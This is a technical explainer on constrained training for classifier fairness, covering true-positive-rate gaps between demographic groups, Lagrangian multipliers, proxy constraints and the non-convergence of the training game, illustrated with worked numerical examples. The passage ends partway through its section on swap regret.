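# Constrained training for classifier fairness: limiting per-group performance gaps and setting the strength of the limit

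## Performance gaps between groups and how they are measured

A classifier predicts an unknown fact about a case from known ones, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, or whether a message is hate speech. It can be right most of the time and still make errors far more often for one part of the population than for the rest. The field of algorithmic fairness studies these failures, and constrained training is one of its remedies. Constrained training minimises prediction errors as usual, but subject to stated limits on other quantities, here the performance gaps between demographic groups.

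In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays. On a set of 666 X-rays, it detected three conditions about as well as board-certified radiologists or better, but its rate of missed cases differed more between demographic groups than theirs did. The team then compared the model's miss rates for women and men on 48 findings in a Spanish dataset. The rates differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of the findings, and by 24 points for multiple nodules. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from 2026, reports that research on chest X-ray models has repeatedly found such differences.

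### From training loss to the true positive rate

Y is the true answer in a case, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and Ŷ is the classifier's guess. Training uses examples with known answers. A loss function assigns a number to each bad guess, and the training procedure adjusts the classifier to make the average loss over the examples as low as possible. Every example counts equally in that average, so a large group affects the result more than a small one.

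A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, that has long been a basis for unjustified mistreatment and that the law often singles out for that reason. Deleting it from the data rarely helps. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses browsing history as an example. Each website a user visits reveals very little about their sex, but many websites together reveal it with high accuracy. A classifier trained without the attribute can therefore learn much the same function as one trained with it.

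Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor guide when positives are rare. A classifier that always predicts "no fatal accident next year" is almost never wrong about any one person, but it is useless. This is a reason to measure the true positive rate (TPR), or sensitivity in medicine, which is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The miss rate is one minus the TPR, so a gap in miss rates between two groups is the same size as the gap in their TPRs. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier wrongly marks as positive.

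Suppose a classifier screens 3,000 people from two groups:

| | Members | Positives | Found | TPR | Deviation from overall TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2,000 | 800 | 720 | 0.90 | +0.04 |
| Group B | 1,000 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 3,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 0.86 | |

The classifier misses fewer people in group B (60) than in group A (80), but its miss rate is three times as high in group B (30% against 10%). The overall TPR of 0.86 is close to group A's because four-fifths of the positives are in group A. For the same reason, training on the average gives little weight to group B. One more positive found in either group raises the overall TPR by the same amount, although it raises the group's own TPR four times as much in group B as in group A.

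### Equal opportunity, equalised odds and demographic parity

Whether the table shows an unfair classifier depends on what ought to be equal. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that remain standard. Equal opportunity asks for the same true positive rate in every group. With G for group membership:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

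The classifier above fails, at 0.90 against 0.70. In lending, where a positive is someone who would repay, the criterion means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. It asks nothing about those who would default. Equalised odds is stricter and covers them too, by requiring equal false positive rates as well:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

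The older criterion of demographic parity ignores the true answer altogether and compares only how often the classifier says yes:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by accepting well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. This can happen without any ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the example, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are actually positive. A perfect classifier would accept exactly those people, so it would violate demographic parity by 20 percentage points while meeting both of the other criteria. This second objection is strong where the recorded labels are trustworthy, as with a confirmed diagnosis, but weaker where they come from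 biased decisions, because equal opportunity takes the labels as given.

The terms vary somewhat between papers. "Equal opportunity" usually means equal true positive rates, but *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) uses it for equal false positive rates, the other condition of equalised odds.

### Average and maximum violation

No trained classifier has exactly equal rates across groups, so researchers need to measure how unequal the rates are. With 80 groups, comparing every pair takes 3,160 comparisons, while comparing each group with the overall rate takes only 80. If every group's rate is within some amount of the overall rate, no two groups' rates can differ by more than twice that amount.

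Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, summarise the deviations in two ways. The average violation is the mean size of the deviation over all n groups, ignoring its sign:

average violation = (1/n) × Σ |TPR_g − TPR|

The maximum violation is the largest gap for any single group, max |TPR_g − TPR|. In the two-group example, the average gap is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10 and the maximum is 0.16.

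The average and maximum violations can differ widely when there are many groups. If seven groups sit exactly at the overall rate and an eighth falls 0.16 below it, the maximum violation is 0.16 but the average is only 0.02. Subramanian and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, with no fairness measures, to detect hate speech in tweets. They found an average violation of 0.10 across 80 subgroups of authors and a maximum of 0.34. The maximum can be unreliable because the group that sets it is often tiny, with a rate that is mostly noise. Neither measure shows whether a gap closed because one group's rate improved or because another's worsened. Both violations would fall to zero if the classifier found 180 of group B's positives, or if it found only 560 of group A's.

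### Groups made from several attributes

These measures all require a list of groups. The list is obvious for one attribute, but there are three ways to draw it up for several, which *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) sets out formally. The first takes the attributes one at a time, so that race and sex, each with two values, give four overlapping groups. The second takes full intersections, such as white women, so that everybody belongs to exactly one group. The third takes every subgroup defined by any subset of the attributes, which includes women, white people and white women. For k two-valued attributes, this third method gives 3^k combinations, because each attribute is either fixed at one of its two values or left open. One of these combinations leaves every attribute open and is the whole population.

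| Definition of groups | k binary attributes | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute at a time | 2k | 4 | 8 |
| Full intersections | 2^k | 4 | 16 |
| Every subgroup | 3^k − 1 | 8 | 80 |

The choice of groups matters because a classifier can look fair on each single attribute and still have large gaps at the intersections. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and illustrate it with a classifier that accepts all Black men and white women and nobody else. If each of the four intersections has 100 actual positives, the classifier's TPR is 0.50 for men, women, Black people and white people, so every single-attribute violation is zero. At the intersections, the TPR is either 1 or 0, so every violation is 0.50.

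Milder versions of that classifier turn up in practice. In the chest X-ray tests, Yang, Liu and colleagues found that the model wrongly declared patients healthy substantially more often in some intersectional subgroups, including Black women. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a case study on government data, reports that people in the category "Africa" showed a very small error gap when the analysis took one attribute at a time, so an auditor who stopped there would have passed the system. But they had the highest mean error rates of all the intersectional subgroups.

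In principle, limiting the TPR gaps of full intersections is enough to limit those of broader groups. A broad group's TPR is a weighted average of the TPRs of the intersections inside it, so it cannot differ from the overall rate by more than the worst of them does. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo prove a general version of this and show that the reverse does not hold. But they note that in finite samples most intersections are often empty, and the others may hold only a handful of positives, which makes their TPRs hard to estimate. Group B's TPR of 0.70 rests on 200 positives, which gives a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points, so its shortfall of 16 points is hard to attribute to chance. In a subgroup with 10 positives, the margin would be about 28 points, and the same shortfall could easily be due to chance.

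Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues on these grounds against the common practice of computing one number per group and comparing it with a fixed threshold. This practice raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes replacing it with statistical tests that adapt to group size, and stating openly when a group is too small to judge. Kearns and colleagues instead multiply each group's deviation by its share of the population, so empty groups have no effect. But a group that makes up 1% of the population and falls 30 percentage points short adds only 0.003 to the measure, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for examining small groups.

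### The accuracy-fairness frontier

Narrowing a gap may reduce accuracy, and the accuracy-fairness frontier separates the question of how much accuracy is lost from the question of how much one should give up. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, imagine a hospital whose diagnostic algorithm has an error rate of 10% for Blue patients and 50% for Red patients. A second algorithm, with error rates of 10% for Blue and 30% for Red, would be better on any reasonable view, because neither group is worse off and the gap is smaller. A third, with 15% for Blue and 25% for Red, narrows the gap further but makes more errors on Blue patients. Someone who cares most about the worse-off group will prefer the third algorithm, while someone who wants the fewest errors in a mostly Blue population will prefer the second. The frontier is the set of models left after removing every model that another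 available model beats on accuracy or fairness without being worse on the other, as the second algorithm beats the first.

The frontier's shape depends on the data. Liang and colleagues show that when the inputs are much more informative about one group than the other, the frontier can include a stretch where both groups' errors rise while the gap between them falls. If the best algorithm for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group, there is no such stretch, so narrowing the gap cannot justify raising both groups' errors.

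Experimenters use a simpler plot, with overall performance on one axis and fairness violation on the other. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo train the same kind of classifier many times, varying the tolerance (the largest deviation from the overall rate that they allow), and plot a point for each run. The outer edge of the points is the method's frontier. Two methods can be compared only through such curves, because almost any method can look fairer at one setting if it gives up enough accuracy. The curves are also estimates. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show that a model fitted to limited data falls short of the frontier point its designer aimed for, and that the loss can be mostly in one group.

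### Before, during and after training

Remedies can be applied before, during or after training. Before training, an engineer can change the data, for instance by giving group B's examples more weight or by sampling more of them. During training, the engineer can change what the procedure optimises. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, notes that researchers consider this approach powerful because fairness becomes part of what the model learns, but also resource-intensive, specific to the model and harder to fit into an existing pipeline. After training, the engineer can adjust the model's outputs without changing the model. Most classifiers produce a score and predict a positive above some threshold, so lowering the threshold for group B until the classifier finds 180 of its 200 positives would equalise the TPRs in the example. This would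 also cause more false alarms in group B, and the system would need to know each person's group when it makes the decision.

The main dispute is whether to limit performance gaps with constraints or a fixed penalty. In constrained training, the engineer sets the largest acceptable deviation for each group, and the algorithm adjusts how strongly it penalises violations until the model complies. A fixed penalty is simpler. The engineer adds an unfairness term to the loss, with a weight chosen beforehand, and training trades it off against accuracy. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) favour constraints, partly because a limit on a gap has a plain meaning, unlike a penalty weight. They concede that constraints make the optimisation problem harder, which is an argument for the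 penalty.

A neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers, its internal representation, which usually carries information about group membership. Representation debiasing tries to remove that information from the trained network's vectors, for example by nullspace projection, and then fits a small classifier on what remains. This avoids retraining the large model, but it sets no target for any group's TPR. It relies on the hope that a classifier without group information will perform equally well for all groups. All of these methods may be unnecessary if reweighting the data or setting a separate threshold for each group works about as well.

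## Writing the limit on deviation as a constrained problem

A hospital might require that each patient group's true positive rate (TPR), the share of its sick patients that a diagnostic classifier detects, be within five percentage points of the overall TPR. Supporters of constrained training want the engineer to write this limit into the training problem and let the procedure look for the most accurate classifier that meets it.

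Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning in general. A model either meets a stated limit or does not, so others can check the result and contest the limit, and anyone who relaxes it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but the change can pass for routine tuning. They restrict the argument to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that a penalty may better describe the aims of an organisation willing to trade smaller gaps against accuracy. The argument also depends on having a defensible number, since the method does not show whether the limit should be three points or five.

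### The constraint and its symbols

Subramanian and colleagues wrote the problem as follows for their text classifiers:

minimise ℓ(θ) over θ, subject to γ_g × |φ_g − φ| ≤ ν for every group g

The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and ℓ(θ) is the loss on the training examples. φ_g is the model's performance on group g, and φ is its performance on everyone. Both are TPRs here, although the same form works for other rates. The tolerance ν is the largest deviation allowed. The group weight γ_g scales a group's deviation before it is compared with ν, and for now it is 1 for every group. The whole condition is called the performance-deviation constraint.

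The earlier example had TPRs of 0.90 in group A, 0.70 in group B and 0.86 overall. With ν = 0.05, group A's deviation of 0.04 is within the limit, and group B's deviation of 0.16 exceeds it by 0.11.

A limit on deviation from the overall rate is not quite a limit on the gap between groups. Group A has 800 of the 1,000 positives, so φ = 0.8φ_A + 0.2φ_B, and therefore:

φ − φ_B = 0.8(φ_A − φ_B)

φ_A − φ = 0.2(φ_A − φ_B)

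Group B's constraint limits the gap between the two groups to 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, while group A's constraint alone would allow a gap of 0.25. With only two groups and equal weights, the constraint on the group with fewer positives alone determines the largest allowed gap.

The absolute value hides two separate requirements, that a group must not fall too far below the overall rate and must not rise too far above it. Written out, the example has four inequalities:

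| Requirement | Current value | Limit | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ_A − φ ≤ 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| φ − φ_A ≤ 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| φ_B − φ ≤ 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| φ − φ_B ≤ 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

A negative violation is slack, the room left before the limit is reached. The 80 subgroups in the hate speech data would give 160 inequalities, two per subgroup, and at most one of each pair can be violated at a time.

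### The Lagrangian as a game

Ordinary training changes the parameters a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss, and it has no built-in way to respect a limit. The usual remedy is to fold the limits into the loss. The Lagrangian adds each group's violation, times a multiplier λ_g that cannot be negative:

L(θ, λ) = ℓ(θ) + Σ λ_g × (γ_g|φ_g − φ| − ν)

The procedure minimises L over the model and maximises it over the multipliers, which is equivalent to solving the constrained problem. If a model breaks group B's limit, the bracket for group B is positive, so L grows without bound as λ_B grows. If a model meets every limit, no bracket is positive, so the largest L that any multipliers can produce is the loss itself. Minimising this largest L therefore selects the model with the lowest loss among those that meet every limit.

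Researchers describe this as a zero-sum game between two players, one choosing the model to make L small and the other choosing the multipliers to make it large. Subramanian and colleagues alternate between the two, updating the model with the multipliers fixed and then the multipliers with the model fixed. The model's update is the harder one, because a TPR is a count of correct answers and has no useful gradient. The multipliers' update needs only the measured violation. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, a software library for constrained deep learning, note that the gradient of L with respect to a multiplier is simply the violation of its constraint. This gives the basic rule:

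new λ_g = max(0, λ_g + η × violation of group g's constraint)

The dual step size η sets how fast the multipliers move. Suppose ν = 0.05, the group weights are 1, η = 0.5 and the multipliers start at zero. Group B's violation is 0.11, so λ_B rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055. Group A has slack of 0.01, which would push λ_A down to −0.005, so the rule leaves it at zero.

Suppose the model then improves on group B in steps, while it goes on finding 720 of group A's 800 positives:

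| Positives found in B | φ_B | φ | Violation | λ_B after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.700 | 0.860 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 150 | 0.750 | 0.870 | 0.07 | 0.090 |
| 165 | 0.825 | 0.885 | 0.01 | 0.095 |
| 170 | 0.850 | 0.890 | −0.01 | 0.090 |

The multiplier keeps rising even as the violation shrinks, because each update adds to its previous value. It falls only once the constraint is satisfied with slack. With a dual step size of zero, the multiplier would never change and the method would become a fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues point out.

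*Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020) keeps the absolute value, updates the multipliers after each full pass through the training data and caps them at a preset maximum. Splitting the absolute value into two inequalities is safer when the updates rely on small batches. Suppose group B's true TPR equals the overall rate of 0.70, but each batch contains only ten of the group's positives. The batch estimates will be off by about 0.11 on average, in either direction. With the absolute value, an average error of that size appears to exceed the limit by 0.06, so λ_B rises even though there is no gap. With two inequalities, errors in opposite directions largely cancel, and both multipliers stay small.

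### How the group weight changes the tolerance

Subramanian and colleagues set γ_g either to 1 or to the number of people in the group divided by the number of positives among them. The ratio is 2,000/800 = 2.5 for group A and 1,000/200 = 5 for group B. Dividing both sides of the constraint by γ_g gives |φ_g − φ| ≤ ν/γ_g, so each group has an effective tolerance of ν/γ_g. The table adds two invented subgroups to the example:

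| Group | Members | Positives | γ_g | Effective tolerance at ν = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 800 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Few members, common positives | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Many members, rare positives | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.0025 |

Subramanian and colleagues intend the weight to give a smaller allowance to groups that are underrepresented in the positive class. But the weight depends on how common positives are within the group, not on the group's size, so the subgroup of 20 people gets the loosest limit in the table. The last row shows the opposite problem, where the weight sets the strictest limit even though the TPR estimate can be least reliable. With ten positives, a subgroup's TPR can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so it can meet a tolerance of 0.0025 only if the overall TPR is almost exactly one of those values.

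The weight also makes the multiplier grow faster. With ν = 0.25 and γ_B = 5, group B's tolerance is still 0.05, but its measured violation is 5 × 0.16 − 0.25 = 0.55, five times the earlier figure. One update with η = 0.5 raises λ_B to 0.275. The Lagrangian also multiplies the deviation by γ_B, so the coefficient on group B's deviation becomes 0.275 × 5 = 1.375, which is 25 times the 0.055 in the unweighted version, for the same effective limit. An engineer who changes the group weights may therefore need a smaller dual step size.

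The population weighting that Kearns and colleagues use has the opposite effect, loosening the limit for small groups. Applied to TPRs, it would multiply group A's 0.04 by its positives' share of the population, 800/3,000, and group B's 0.16 by 200/3,000. Both products are about 0.011, so the rule would treat the two deviations as equally serious. This weighting has a statistical purpose and Subramanian's has a protective one, and no formula satisfies both. Confusingly, Kearns and colleagues use γ for the tolerance itself.

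### A multiplier reweights the groups

The Lagrangian looks like a new kind of loss, but its effect is to change how much each training example counts. Suppose the loss is the error rate, so every mistake on the 3,000 people costs 1/3,000. While group B is below the overall rate, its term in the Lagrangian (with γ_B = 1) is:

λ_B(φ − φ_B − ν) = λ_B(0.8φ_A − 0.8φ_B − ν)

Finding one more positive in group B raises φ_B by 1/200 and so lowers this term by 0.004λ_B. Finding one more in group A raises φ_A by 1/800 and so increases the term by 0.001λ_B. Multiplying by 3,000 expresses these amounts in ordinary mistakes:

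| Training example | Weight | At λ_B = 0.055 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in group B | 1 + 12λ_B | 1.66 |
| Positive in group A | 1 − 3λ_B | 0.835 |
| Negative in either group | 1 | 1 |

After the first update, a missed positive in group B carries about twice as much weight as one in group A. The total weight on positives is still 1,000, because the weight added to the 200 positives in group B equals the weight removed from the 800 in group A. A missed positive in group B now also carries more weight than a false alarm there, so the classifier will tend to raise more false alarms in group B.

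At λ_B = 1/3, the positives in group A have zero weight, and above 1/3 their weight is negative. The procedure can then lower the Lagrangian by misclassifying them, which is one way a constraint can cause levelling down (closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off).

The same idea appears in boosting, which builds a classifier from many simple ones, each fitted to reweighted examples. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) expresses equal opportunity as a requirement that the total weight of the positives be nearly equal across groups. In the example, each positive in group B would need four times the weight of one in group A, which corresponds to λ_B = 0.125. The boosting method fixes this balance in advance, while constrained training adjusts the weights until the measured TPRs are within the limit.

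### Origins and the reduction to cost-sensitive classification

*Fairness Constraints* (2015) proposed two constrained problems. The first maximises accuracy subject to a fairness limit, which suits an organisation that must comply with a fairness rule. The second maximises fairness subject to a limit on lost accuracy, which suits an organisation whose business needs a certain level of accuracy.

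Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, minimised the loss while requiring the difference between two groups' error rates to stay between −ε and ε. This problem was hard to solve directly, so they instead limited the covariance between group membership and how far misclassified people lay from the decision boundary. In one synthetic dataset, where the same group had both more false positives and more false negatives, limiting one gap could widen the other, and limiting both caused a large drop in accuracy. Similarly, a limit on TPR deviations does not restrict false positives.

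Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, freed the method from any particular type of classifier. A reduction turns a new problem into a series of familiar ones that existing software can solve. Here the familiar problem is cost-sensitive classification, in which every training example comes with one cost for answering no and another for answering yes, and the software finds the classifier with the lowest total cost. The algorithm repeats four steps:

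1. It works out the two costs for each example from the current multipliers.
2. It trains a classifier on those costs.
3. It measures the new classifier's violations and shifts the multipliers towards the constraints that the classifier breaks.
4. It averages all the classifiers and multipliers so far, and stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its choice.

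Their cost formula gives the same weights as the algebra above. At λ_B = 0.055, a positive in group B costs 1 if the classifier predicts negative and −0.66 if it predicts positive, a difference of 1.66. For a positive in group A, the costs are 1 and 0.165, a difference of 0.835. Most software accepts only positive weights, so the method uses the absolute difference as the weight and the lower-cost prediction as the label. Once λ_B exceeds 1/3, predicting positive has the higher cost for group A's positives, so the method relabels them as negatives.

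The result is a stochastic classifier, which draws one model at random from a set for each prediction. Mixing models makes intermediate rates possible. If one model finds 70% of group B's positives and another finds 90%, using each half the time gives an average of 80%. Mixing also guarantees that the game has a solution, because a mixture's error rate and constrained rates are averages of its models' rates. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, so a long list of groups does not by itself make the method impractical. They also cap the sum of the multipliers. A higher cap brings the result closer to full compliance, but the algorithm may need more rounds.

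For those who want a single model, they suggest trying a grid of multiplier values and keeping the classifier with the preferred balance of accuracy and fairness. With two groups and equal opportunity, the grid has one dimension, because one number fixes both groups' weights. With four groups and equalised odds, it has six, which they consider too much computation to be practical.

Kearns and colleagues dealt with subgroups too numerous to list. In each round of their version of the game, an Auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst weighted violation, and a Learner retrains the classifier in response. The search amounts to predicting the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. They prove that this is computationally hard in the worst case, but in their test on a dataset about communities and crime, ordinary learning heuristics approximately equalised false positive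 rates across every group that a linear rule on 18 protected attributes could define.

### What the final multiplier means

Once training has settled, the multipliers show which limits affected the result. A multiplier of zero means that the limit does not worsen the objective. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general rule that a constraint met with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, which is called complementary slackness. Group A's limit is an example. But multipliers also start at zero, so a zero early in training, or after training with a tiny dual step size, may only mean that the updates have had little effect yet. Comparing the measured deviation with the limit shows which explanation applies.

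If a group's multiplier settles at a positive value, the group is exactly at its limit and the limit is reducing accuracy. The multiplier's size is the rate at which the loss would fall if the engineer relaxed the tolerance. If λ_B settled at 0.09, raising ν from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower the error rate by about 0.0009, or roughly three mistakes among the 3,000 people. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) uses the same interpretation to decide which constraints to relax, since the solution is highly sensitive to a constraint with a large multiplier. For a hospital, the multipliers would show which group's limit reduces accuracy the most.

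According to Ramirez and colleagues, a multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can satisfy the constraint. This is rarely the reason when the only limits are on TPR, because a classifier that labels everyone positive has a TPR of 1 in every group and so meets any limit on deviations. Kearns and colleagues use such constant classifiers to guarantee that their problem has a solution. If λ_B keeps growing, a second requirement, such as a cap on false positives, may conflict with the first, or training may be failing to find a model that complies. An engineer should also check that the classifier is not drifting towards labelling everyone positive.

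These interpretations are exact only under certain conditions. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* derives complementary slackness by assuming strong duality, which means that the answer is the same whether one minimises or maximises first. Convex problems, in which the loss and constraints have no local minima that are not also global, normally have this property, but problems involving neural networks generally do not. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, construct a small problem in which the model that minimises the Lagrangian breaks a constraint whatever the multipliers, so the game cannot settle on a single model and set of multipliers. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) adds that without convexity the best multipliers may describe only an average over several models.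 A settled multiplier is therefore a useful clue about a neural network, but its gaps still need to be measured.

### Limits on differences and limits on ratios

The performance-deviation constraint limits the difference between two rates, whereas many legal and policy rules limit their ratio. The four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines, as quoted by Agarwal and colleagues, requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Research uses both forms. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) limits the difference between two groups' statistics, while *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) keeps the rates of positive predictions for two groups of criminal defendants within a factor of 0.9.

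Meeting one kind of limit does not guarantee meeting the other, as three pairs of rates show:

| Rates in two groups | Difference | Difference at most 0.05? | Smaller ÷ larger | Ratio at least 0.80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.20 | No | 0.78 | No |
| 0.90 and 0.75 | 0.15 | No | 0.83 | Yes |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | 0.50 | No |

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, use the last pair as false positive rates in predicting reoffending. The rates differ by only one percentage point, but one group faces twice the risk of a false accusation. They define the ratio gap as one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, and show that it equals the difference divided by the larger rate. Rates never exceed 1, so the ratio gap is at least as large as the difference. A ratio gap of at most 0.05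 therefore guarantees a difference of at most 0.05, but a difference of 0.05 can occur with almost any ratio when both rates are small.

For these reasons, they recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They also asked five research groups that had used one of the two forms in training why they chose it. All five had used differences, simply because earlier papers did.

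The recommendation needs care with TPRs, because a ratio depends on whether one counts successes or failures. TPRs of 0.98 and 0.94 have a ratio of 0.96, which passes the four-fifths test. But the miss rates are 0.02 and 0.06, so one group's sick patients are three times as likely to be missed. The difference is 0.04 either way. A ratio of miss rates reflects what matters to those patients, but it is unstable when misses are few. Among 200 positives, miss rates of 0.01 and 0.02 correspond to only two and four missed patients.

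The choice makes little difference to the training procedure. Multiplying out the ratio turns "φ_B must be at least 80% of φ_A" into 0.8φ_A − φ_B ≤ 0, and Cotter and colleagues write a version of the 80% rule in this form. In the example, the left side is 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02, so the limit is broken. An update with a dual step size of 0.5 would raise its multiplier from 0 to 0.01.

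## Training when the constraint has no useful gradient

A limit on true positive rates (TPRs) gives gradient-based training no direction to follow, because a small change to the parameters usually changes no predictions. With neural networks, the game between the model and the multipliers may also have no equilibrium. In 2018, Cotter and colleagues proposed a method for both problems that outputs a stochastic classifier.

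### Replacing a count with a smooth function

Suppose a classifier predicts a positive when a case's score is above zero. Group B in the running example has 200 positives, so its TPR can change only in steps of 1/200, or 0.005. A small change to the parameters during training shifts the scores slightly, but the TPR stays the same unless one of those 200 cases' scores crosses zero. The TPR's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the TPR jumps.

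The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the count. Two common ones are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)) for a score s, which approximates "found", and the hinge, max(0, 1 − s), which approximates "missed". Here they are for five invented positives:

| Score | Found | Sigmoid | Missed | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.8 |
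| −0.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.2 |
| −2.0 | 0 | 0.12 | 1 | 3.0 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.56** | **0.40** | **1.00** |

The sigmoid average is close to the true TPR, but the sigmoid is nearly flat for cases that the model gets badly wrong. At a score of −10 its slope is about 0.00005, so those cases hardly affect the update. The *FAQ* for the software library Cooper lists vanishing constraint gradients among the reasons why multipliers can grow without any effect on the model. The hinge keeps a slope of 1 on every missed case, and it never falls below the true count of misses, so a model that meets a hinge-based limit also meets the real one. The drawback is a wide safety margin. In the table, the hinge gives a miss rate of 100% when the true rate is 40%.

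This margin causes a problem if the multiplier update also uses the surrogate. Suppose group B meets its limit with slack of 0.01, but the hinge version of the same constraint is still violated by 0.30. With a dual step size of 0.5, the multiplier would rise by 0.15, and training would put more weight on a constraint the model already meets.

Cotter and colleagues avoid this by using the surrogate only for the model player, because the multipliers' update needs no gradient. Each round therefore has two steps:

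1. The model player lowers the loss plus each multiplier times its surrogate violation.
2. The multiplier player counts the actual errors in each group and updates the multipliers from the true violations.

A surrogate in this one-sided role is called a proxy constraint. It determines the direction of the model's update, while the true counts determine how much weight the constraint gets. In the example, the multiplier would fall by 0.005 instead of rising by 0.15. This matters most when the limit comes from a rule about numbers of decisions, such as the 80% rule, because the rule applies to the actual decisions and not to a hinge function.

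### A game that never settles

The second difficulty arises even when every function is smooth. Cotter and colleagues' counterexample has two parameters, which range over a rectangle, and three linear constraints. The points that satisfy all three constraints form a triangle inside the rectangle. The loss is strictly concave (dome-shaped), and it stays so when multiples of the linear constraints are added, so its lowest point over the rectangle is always at a corner. All four corners lie outside the triangle, so the model player's best reply always breaks a constraint. The multiplier player then gains by raising that constraint's multiplier.

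A one-parameter example shows the cycle. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the loss be −θ², and require θ ≤ 0.5 and −θ ≤ 0.5. The best compliant models are θ = 0.5 and θ = −0.5, both with a loss of −0.25. With the multipliers at zero, the model goes to one end, say θ = 1. That breaks the first constraint, so its multiplier rises and the model jumps to θ = −1. This breaks the second constraint, so its multiplier rises until it overtakes the first and the model jumps back to θ = 1, a cycle that can continue forever.

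A mixture of these models does much better than any one of them. A classifier that uses θ = 1 half the time and θ = −1 the other half has an average θ of 0, which meets both constraints. Its average loss is −1, lower than any single model that meets the constraints can reach. But the constraints hold only for the mixture. In a fairness problem, one saved model might perform worse on group A and another on group B, with the two gaps cancelling out on average.

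### Why the multiplier player minimises swap regret

With proxy constraints the game is no longer zero-sum, because the players use different functions, and finding an equilibrium in such games is computationally hard in general. Cotter and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker condition that an algorithm can reach. They use weights that sum to 1, with λ_0 on the loss and λ_g on the constraint for group g, so the ratio λ_g/λ_0 plays the part of the earlier multiplier. With v_g for a group's true violation and ṽ_g for the surrogate version, the two aims are:

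model player: minimise λ_0 × ℓ(θ) + Σ λ_g × ṽ_g(θ)

multiplier player: maximise Σ λ_g × v_g(θ)

The multiplier player receives zero payoff for weight on the loss, λ_0, so it gains by moving weight there only when the constraints have slack. A high λ_0 is therefore a sign that the current model complies, so the final classifier draws each round's model with probability proportional to that round's λ_0.

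Regret is the amount by which a player would have done better under some alternative. External regret compares the player's record with the best single choice, held fixed throughout. Swap regret compares it with the best rule of the form "whenever you put weight on one item, put it on another instead". One such swap moves the weight on the loss to group g, and it would have gained λ_0 × v_g in each round. Two invented rounds show why that quantity matters:

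| Round | λ_0 | v_g | λ_0 × v_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.02 | +0.016 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.010 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **−0.03** | **+0.006** |

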